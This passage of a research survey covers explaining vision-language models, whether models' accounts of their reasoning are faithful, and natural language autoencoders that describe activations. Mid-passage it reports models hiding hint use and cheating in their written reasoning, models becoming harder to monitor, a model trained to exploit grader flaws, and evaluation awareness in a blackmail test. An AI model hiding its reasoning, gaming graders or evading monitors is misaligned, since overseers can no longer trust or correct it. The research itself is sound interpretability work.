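All these measures depend on what the researcher puts in place of a missing input. Swift and colleagues normally used the average over all patients. When they instead used zeros, which were unlike anything in the training data, the measured interaction in one model rose from 3.0 to 12.1 per cent. Agarwal's blank image has the same weakness, because no real X-ray is blank.

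Leaving the picture out altogether can also distort the score. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models asked about a missing picture may describe one anyway and base their reasoning on the description. A score that seems to come from the note alone may then depend partly on an X-ray that the model made up. An X-ray from a healthy patient is a more natural replacement. Comparing against it shows only why the model said "enlarged heart" rather than "normal", but that may be what the radiologist wants to know.

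### Which word goes with which part of the picture?

Four scores show that the X-ray and the note interact, but not which parts of them do. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, computed interactions between single words and image patches in models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a caption. They hid many different combinations of patches and words, recorded the score each time, and fitted a formula that predicts the score from the set $M$ of parts still visible:

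$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here $e_i$ is the separate effect of part $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the additional effect of having parts $i$ and $j$ together. Each part stayed visible with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.7 leaves most of the picture and caption in place, which makes the inputs less unnatural. The method needs a lot of computation. A picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs of parts, and the researchers used about two million scores for each explanation.

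The test of the method used pictures made by joining four photographs of different objects, with captions that named between one and four of the objects. A good explanation should link each word to its object. Ordinary Shapley values scored 0.70 when the caption named one object but only 0.37 when it named all four, where a random explanation scores 0.25. Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86 in the same two cases. Part of this difference follows from the design of the test, because a method that gives each patch a single score cannot link that patch to a particular word.

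The links can show mistakes that a heatmap would hide. In one example, the word "doll" in a caption was linked most strongly to a patch of the picture containing the printed word "dollar". The model gave a high score for the wrong reason. An ordinary heatmap might have highlighted the same patch without showing which word it matched.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) used similar scores for models that answer questions about pictures. When a model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?", the brown dog had positive interactions with the question and the white dog had negative ones. When asked the colour of the top of a bottle in a fridge, the same model answered "orange" instead of "white", and the question had strong positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. A positive interaction means that a word and a patch reinforced each other, which can lead to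 a wrong answer as well as a right one. The method replaced hidden patches with zeros, which also inflated the interaction in the tumour models, so the sizes of its scores are uncertain.

### Shared, separate and combined information

A single interaction score can also hide two effects that cancel out. Partial information decomposition avoids this by dividing the information that a picture and a text provide about a model's answer into four parts. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes it as

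$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

The left side measures how much the picture $X_V$ and the text $X_L$ together reduce uncertainty about the answer $Y$. Redundant information $R$ is available from either input alone, $U_V$ comes only from the picture, and $U_L$ comes only from the text. Synergy $S$ is available only from the two together. In an example from *GeoPID* (2026), a text praises a tidy room, but the picture shows a mess. Someone needs both to realise that the praise isn't sincere. A model that made too little use of the picture interpreted the praise as sincere.

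The usual measure of interaction between the picture and the text equals redundancy minus synergy, $R-S$. A value of zero may mean that there is neither, or that there are large, equal amounts of both. The decomposition separates the two, but researchers have to estimate it from many examples, so it can describe how a model handles a set of questions but not why the model made a particular diagnosis.

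Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied information decomposition to 26 open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. To estimate what the picture or the text contributed alone, they replaced the other with random noise that had the same average and spread as real inputs. Redundancy and picture-only information were small throughout, so the models differed mainly in synergy and text-only information. On two sets of questions about ordinary pictures, models with more synergy were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.75. On medical questions and on one test for false descriptions, synergy was lower and text-only information was higher.

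Xiu and colleagues then removed the pictures. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two sets and 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two. This supports the claim that synergy reflects use of the picture, at least where synergy is high. Among the model families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 depended more on text.

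They also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 to see when synergy appears. Synergy stayed low while only the projector was being trained, and rose once the language model was being trained as well, on answering questions about pictures.

### How much do models rely on text?

The simplest measure of reliance is each modality's share of the credit. *MM-SHAP* (2022) adds up the sizes of the Shapley values for all text tokens and all image patches, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total:

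$$\text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied this to four models that are now old. Text accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the credit when the models answered questions about photographs. The text included the question, which a model needs in order to answer, so the high text share doesn't show that the models ignored the pictures. In the two-input example, the text share would be 50 per cent in each of the first three cases. The picture's share was larger when the same models explained their answers than when they gave them. An explanation that describes the picture may therefore overstate how much the picture influenced the answer.

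Newer models can also do well on picture benchmarks without the pictures. According to *MIRAGE*, four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept about 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when they received no pictures. Guessing can explain part of this. A model that scores 80 per cent with pictures would score 25 per cent by guessing among four options, which is about 31 per cent of its original accuracy. The result is also stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about what the models do when a picture is present. If the text and the picture are each enough to answer a question, a model can answer without the picture but may still use it when it is there. Swapping in a picture that contradicts the text, as Restrepo and colleagues did with X-rays, is a better test of which one the model follows.

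Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measure reliance on text for individual answers. Their example is a model that says bananas are yellow even when the picture shows bananas of another colour. They first record the probabilities $p_{\text{text}}$ that the model gives to each answer without the picture. They then hide different parts of the picture and question. If $S$ is the set of parts still visible, its value is

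$$v(S)=\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The value is positive if the visible parts move the model towards its text-only answer. With $\bar\phi_T$ and $\bar\phi_V$ as the average Shapley values of the words and of the image regions, the score for language prior bias is

$$\text{LPB}=\bar\phi_T-\big[\ln(1+e^{-\bar\phi_V})-\ln 2\big]$$

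A high score means that the text moved the model towards the answer it would have given without the picture, and that the picture did little to change this. Computing the Shapley values from 1,500 runs took 23 seconds per answer. The researchers trained a small network to estimate them in 0.13 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on true-or-false statements about pictures that contradict common sense. In the tenth of answers with the lowest scores, 96 per cent were right, compared with 15 per cent in the tenth with the highest. Much of this gap comes from the choice of questions, since a model could be right only by rejecting the answer that common sense suggests. On more ordinary questions, the score predicted one model's errors only modestly, at 0.63 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A picture of a yellow banana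 would also get little credit, because it confirms the expected answer. They add that a high score is appropriate for questions that need no picture, such as which colour people associate with stop signs.

The score can help developers improve a model. The researchers trained eight models on ordinary yes-or-no questions and penalised high scores. On the unusual pictures, seven of the eight became more accurate than after the same training without the penalty, and the average gain was 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also searched for instructions that lowered a model's score without retraining it. This corrected 30.2 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 1.9 per cent for a fixed instruction. However, the search covered only questions that the model had got wrong, where any change to a true-or-false answer is a correction. The figure therefore does not show how many right answers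 the same instructions would have made wrong.

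## Is a model's own account of its reasoning true?

Researchers must run the model at least several times, and often thousands of times, to measure how much a diagnosis depends on the X-ray. The radiologist could much more easily ask the model whether it used the X-ray, but whether she should believe the reply depends partly on what kind of account it is.

A model can give a reason after its answer, as when it has written "enlarged heart" and a user asks why. That reason may describe what caused the diagnosis, but it came too late to have caused it. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in a chain of thought, and that text can affect the answer. Finally, a model can report on an internal state, such as which concept is active in its layers. Researchers can check such a report by changing the activations.

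### Why the reasons sound right

Suppose the training data contains a question $x$, a person's answer $y$ and the reason $r$ that the person gave for it. Training lowers the loss

$$L=-\log p(r\mid x,y)$$

The person's reason described their own thinking. The loss doesn't compare $r$ with the computation the model would use to reach $y$, so the model learns to write the reasons that people tend to give. Post-training doesn't correct this if the raters see only the text.

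A likely reason can still be true, but where a model works differently from a person, training favours the human version. For example, a model may add two numbers by its own method but say that it carried the one, because it has read thousands of descriptions of people doing so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the training data also contains many examples of people examining their own thoughts, and a model can learn from these to write as if it were examining its own.

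### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) goes further and argues that these accounts are not explanations at all. When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model predicts the tokens of a new reply, as it would for any other question. A real explanation would draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the output, and the reply can't reflect these if the model has no access to them when writing it. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and holds that this is still true when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the reason.

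Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases such as Westlaw listed it. The reply sounded like evidence, but it was only more output from ChatGPT. Sarkar thinks an assistant should warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer to help them think it through.

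Sarkar's argument depends on the claim about access, which is not quite right for activations. When a model gives a reason in the same conversation, its attention heads can read the keys and values at the positions of the question and the answer. These come from the activations that produced the answer, so the model can access some of the relevant information. Experiments have to test whether it uses that information. The hiring experiment supports Sarkar, since supplying the fact that a model had named as missing hardly changed its choice of candidate. The argument is weaker for reasoning that comes before the answer, because that reasoning can influence the answer.

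### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention what influences their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewarded models for exploiting hints, and found that the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

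Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. One kind of hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and rarely had an effect. The other five changed 10,276 answers. For each of these, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint.

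| What the hint claimed | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

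The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and single models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Models reported hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that involved social pressure least often. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. That pattern is a problem for anyone relying on written reasoning to explain ordinary answers, because most influences on those answers are harmless.

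The two tests do not show that models became more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in the newer one, almost twice its earlier score, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and the model itself may have changed. Scores depend heavily on the judging method. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9 because it counted any mention of the professor's opinion.

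People who read only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. Part of it may arise simply because reasoning often restates the prompt, including the hint, while a final answer is short and leaves most things out.

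### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave something out. They argue that reasoning which doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest.

They tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts were unfaithful. Replacing the whole text with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had influenced some answers even though it left out the hint. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it.

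To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, they generated 128 reasoning texts for each question. If $n$ of these lead to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen texts mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k=16$, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in tags or marked by black squares, more samples made little difference.

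If a model mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its texts, 16 independent texts still have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one mention. The high figure therefore shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally sees one text, which probably doesn't. Even reasoning that affected the answer doesn't help her much, because it can lead to the professor's choice without naming the professor. If the model would have chosen C without the hint, and she asks why it chose B instead, that reasoning leaves out what she wanted to know. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make every step false, but some omissions matter more than others when the question is contrastive.

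Hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with naturally worded prompts. Models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias, or took clearly illogical shortcuts to simplify a problem. Models trained to reason at length did better but still made both kinds of mistake.

### Written reasoning in the newest models

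Developers use written reasoning mainly to monitor models, which requires less of the text than explaining them does. A text can omit most of the computation and still show that a model is about to delete someone's files. But written reasoning is becoming less dependable even for monitoring, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is skilled at reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers ordinary and adversarial conditions, including attempts to evade a monitor.

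OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that the trend will continue. The researchers studied two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after pre-training were also better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain architectures. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, and a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use it. But as models get better at unwritten reasoning, their correct answers become weaker evidence that the written steps produced them.

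Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to keep cheating without writing about it.

### Reports on injected concepts

If models could observe their own activations, they would not have to base their accounts on what people usually say. Lindsey set four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state in some way before reporting it. An activation that simply makes the word "love" more likely could produce "I am thinking about love" without meeting this last condition.

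The experiments planted a known state in a model and asked about it. To obtain a direction for a word $w$, Lindsey recorded the activation $h_w$ for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average over other words. The direction then went into the model's activations while it answered a different question:

$$v_w=h_w-\bar h,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v_w$$

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before writing the word for the injected concept, and then identify that concept.

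Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. Before post-training, models succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

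Another experiment addresses Sarkar's argument more directly. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as the text, which Sarkar's argument assumes is impossible. The result also shows that checking a reply against earlier activations can give the wrong answer, because the model claimed a word that Lindsey had written.

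This ability falls far short of explaining a diagnosis. Four out of five injections went unreported or unidentified, and sometimes the concept appeared in the denial itself. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Even successful reports contained details that nobody could verify, such as how intense the thought felt. A model can also detect an injection but fail to name it, and a follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), scores detection and naming separately. Lindsey did not show directly that the models had registered their states before reporting them. Noticing a planted concept is also simpler than working out which of many ordinary activations led to an answer.

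### Training a model to report on itself

Since ordinary training never checks a reason against the computation, an obvious remedy is to add that check. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a model, recorded the results and trained a copy of it to predict them in words. If $q$ is a question about the model and $T(q)$ is the answer from an experiment, the copy learns to minimise

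$$L=-\log p(T(q)\mid q)$$

The loss has the same form as before, but the target is a fact about the model instead of a reason a person gave.

Some questions were about hints. The model received a multiple-choice question ending with a line such as "Hint: A", and the researchers removed the line to see whether the model's answer changed. The copy had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Other questions asked what would happen after activation patching, for example if an activation from a sentence about Rome replaced one from a sentence about Paris. The table shows the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right.

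| Explainer | Removing a hint | Patching an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model scored so low partly because it had not learned the form of answer that an exact match requires. But it also got the substance wrong, predicting a change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint questions when the answer changed in about half of them. Where the answer changed, it named the new one correctly only 10.3 per cent of the time. In this setting, asking an ordinary model whether it relied on a hint is therefore close to useless, but training on tens of thousands of examples makes the answers quite accurate.

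Li and colleagues attribute the copy's lead over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. On the hint questions, though, the copy may lead for a simpler reason. It can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, which takes no insight into how the hint affected Qwen. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what activates a feature. Llama 3 scored 77.0 out of 100 at describing Llama 3.1's features, about the same as Llama 3.1 itself, which scored 76.2. Having similar activations seems to help, whether or not the explainer and the model it explains are the same.

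A correct prediction would be useful to the radiologist either way. If the model could reliably predict whether the diagnosis would change without the note, she would not need to run the test. But the training would have to cover her kind of question, and clinical notes are much more complex than one-line hints. Any errors in the experiments that supplied the training targets also carry over into the reports. Li and colleagues recommend checking the reports against such experiments whenever the stakes are high.

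### "Because the X-ray shows a wide heart"

Suppose the hospital's model writes that the heart is enlarged because the X-ray shows a wide heart shadow. The radiologist can see whether the shadow is wide, but she can't see whether its width led to the diagnosis. To find out, a researcher could edit the X-ray so that the heart has a normal width, leave the note unchanged, and ask the model again for a diagnosis and a reason.

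| Diagnosis after the edit | Reason after the edit | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to normal | Cites the normal width | The original reason was probably true |
| Changes to normal | Still cites a wide heart | The diagnosis used the image, but the reason did not come from it |
| Stays the same | Still cites a wide heart | The model did not take the width from the image |
| Stays the same | Cites something else | The width was not needed, and the reason may be made to fit the diagnosis |

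If the diagnosis stays the same after the edit, the original reason may still be true. The X-ray and the note may each have been enough to produce the diagnosis, as in the case where their interaction was −0.8. The researcher should therefore repeat the edit with the note removed, to see whether the width matters when nothing else supports the diagnosis.

Existing experiments give good reason to doubt models' accounts of their reasoning, although most tested the models' answers rather than the reasons they gave. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's score hardly changed. If it had justified those diagnoses by what the X-ray showed, most of the justifications would probably have been false. *MIRAGE* provides more direct evidence, since models described pictures they had never received and reasoned from those descriptions.

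A model's reason can also describe the picture correctly and still misstate what caused the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank found that pictures had more influence on models' explanations than on their answers. A model could take its diagnosis from the note, then use the X-ray to write its reason, and correctly report a wide heart. The radiologist would check the image, find the description correct, and trust the model's reading of X-rays more than she should.

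In other cases, the deciding feature may be impossible to put into words. Shahgir and colleagues trained models to compare squiggles without naming them, and the models were almost always right, using differences in shape that no ordinary words describe. If asked for a reason, such a model could mention only features that have names, so it would have to leave out much of what decided its answer.

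## Can a model's internal states be translated into prose?

When a radiologist asks a hospital's model to explain a diagnosis, nothing checks the reply against the activations that produced the diagnosis. Researchers have therefore trained separate models to describe activations in ordinary language. Such a model is usually a copy of the one it describes, adapted to accept an activation where it would normally accept a word. These models are hard to train because nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions.

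### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this in *LatentQA* (2024) by controlling what the activations were about. In their training data, a hidden instruction gives an assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers record the assistant's activations during a conversation, then train a second model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instruction to determine the right answers.

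Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave such models more varied training. Their oracles also answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after an activation. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. To give the oracle an activation $v$, the researchers put a placeholder token in its prompt. After the second layer, they add $v$ to the activation $h$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

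$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The hardest test used models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it, so the word appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. An oracle trained only on activations from the original Gemma 2 9B named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. The oracle usually failed, but it could sometimes find information that was not in the text.

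An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar models, simple rewording shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names when asked why an assistant had given a certain answer about electronic locks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts.

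### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs neither a question nor a known answer. A natural language autoencoder judges a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers save the activation $h$ at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
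2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer $V$, receives $h$ in place of a token in a fixed prompt. It writes a description $z$, made up of four or five short passages.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, reads the description but not the activation or the original text. It produces an estimate of $h$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the estimate more accurate.

The researchers scale all activations to length 1. The loss is the average squared distance between an activation and its estimate:

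$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it picks its words at random and gradients don't pass through that choice. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to smaller errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with that of a system that always guesses the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

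$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the data were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The mean is $(0.5,0.5)$, and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$, the squared errors are 0.18 and 0.08, or 0.13 on average. The fraction is then $1-0.13/0.5=0.74$.

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, some runs produced garbled text even as the fraction rose. So they first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. A penalty later kept the verbalizer close to this style. The first stage gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating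 them into French lowered it only slightly, so the two copies were probably not relying on a hidden code.

### A planned rhyme and replies in Russian

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. That alone proves little, because the verbalizer could have detected a comic verse about a carrot and supplied the rhyme itself.

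To test whether the model had planned it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They then added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

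When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation completely with the edited estimate did not change the rhyme.

Adding a direction for "mouse" could also make that word more likely without changing any plan. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, odd answers became more common. The edit changed only the word for the consequence, so a simple push towards certain output words is a less likely explanation here. However, the model's behaviour depended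 on small details of the prompt and did not recur when the researchers used the public version.

The second case began with a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They studied five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

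This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and later found such examples. The discovery supports the hypothesis well, because the descriptions had pointed to something they could check independently. Retraining without the faulty examples, as Goodfire did with its mislabelled pairs, would be a stronger test of whether those examples caused the behaviour.

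### Invented details

One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of a confabulation, a false detail in an otherwise informative description. Many confabulations are related to the text. For instance, when the model read about Korean historical records, a description named a real chronicle that the text never mentioned.

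Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, and the quality of the writing declined. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and use other methods to check what they find.

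Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in descriptions of Qwen3-8B's internal states by using a language model as a judge in the last 50 steps of training. The verbalizer was rewarded for claims that the text supported and penalized for claims that it contradicted. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. During the first 100 steps, the descriptions became better at revealing a text's historical period or the technique behind a mental calculation. They then got worse at both, although the reconstructions kept improving.

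### Do descriptions reveal more than the input?

A description of a model's internal state can be accurate but tell the reader nothing new. For example, anyone could learn that the input text concerns Korean history by reading it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions contain privileged information, which is available only from inside the model. They examined LatentQA's method and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model without training it to read them.

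Earlier studies had tested these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. On six kinds of question, a Llama model using LatentQA's method averaged 64 per cent, and it averaged the same when it received only the original text and no activations. A Ministral model averaged 68 per cent with the text alone and 61 per cent with the activations. These tests therefore couldn't show that the activations had contributed anything.

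The researchers then trained a model on facts about invented people. The model learned the facts, but neither method recovered any of them from its activations. In another version, the people had realistic names, and the researchers shuffled attributes such as nationality and favourite food so they no longer fitted the names. The verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. Those answers seem to have come from the verbalizer's own associations with the names.

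Later results are more favourable. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles with more varied training recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer to three Taboo models that had all received the same text. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each model, so it could not have been repeating the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, often at tokens before the user's message.

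Their other experiment used analogies. For example, they added the activation for "king" to the one for "woman" and subtracted the one for "man", hoping the description would mention "queen". At the most informative position, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the target word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The verbalizer therefore responded to the combined activation, not just to the words that went into it.

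Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can help even when the answer is in the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions therefore revealed knowledge that Qwen did not report when asked, but that a stronger model could get from the text.

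There is a mathematical reason for this. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the activation depends only on the text and the model's weights, and the description depends on the activation. If $Y$ is a fact that the text $T$ settles, then

$$I(Y;z)\leq I(Y;h)\leq I(Y;T)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Descriptions can therefore add information only about the model itself, such as what it has learned, what it plans or which inputs influenced it.

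Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, partly by training it on documents about an invented Oxford study of such flaws. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder found the underlying motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without one. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, but the verbalizer that wrote them had started as a copy of the same model, so it could have taken the name from its own weights instead of the activation. The name is useful to an investigator either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

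### Does the text mean what it says?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction does not test whether a description correctly explains an activation. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the list of words alone. If the rest said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the error would depend only on how much the new wording changed the reconstructed activation, not on whether the model was softening bad news.

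This matters most where no independent check exists. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer but did not. It never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of testing.

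Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would react in the same way as a belief that a test is under way. The description could still be correct, but their argument shows that the reconstruction score gives no reason to prefer one interpretation, and the other experiments have not yet distinguished between them.

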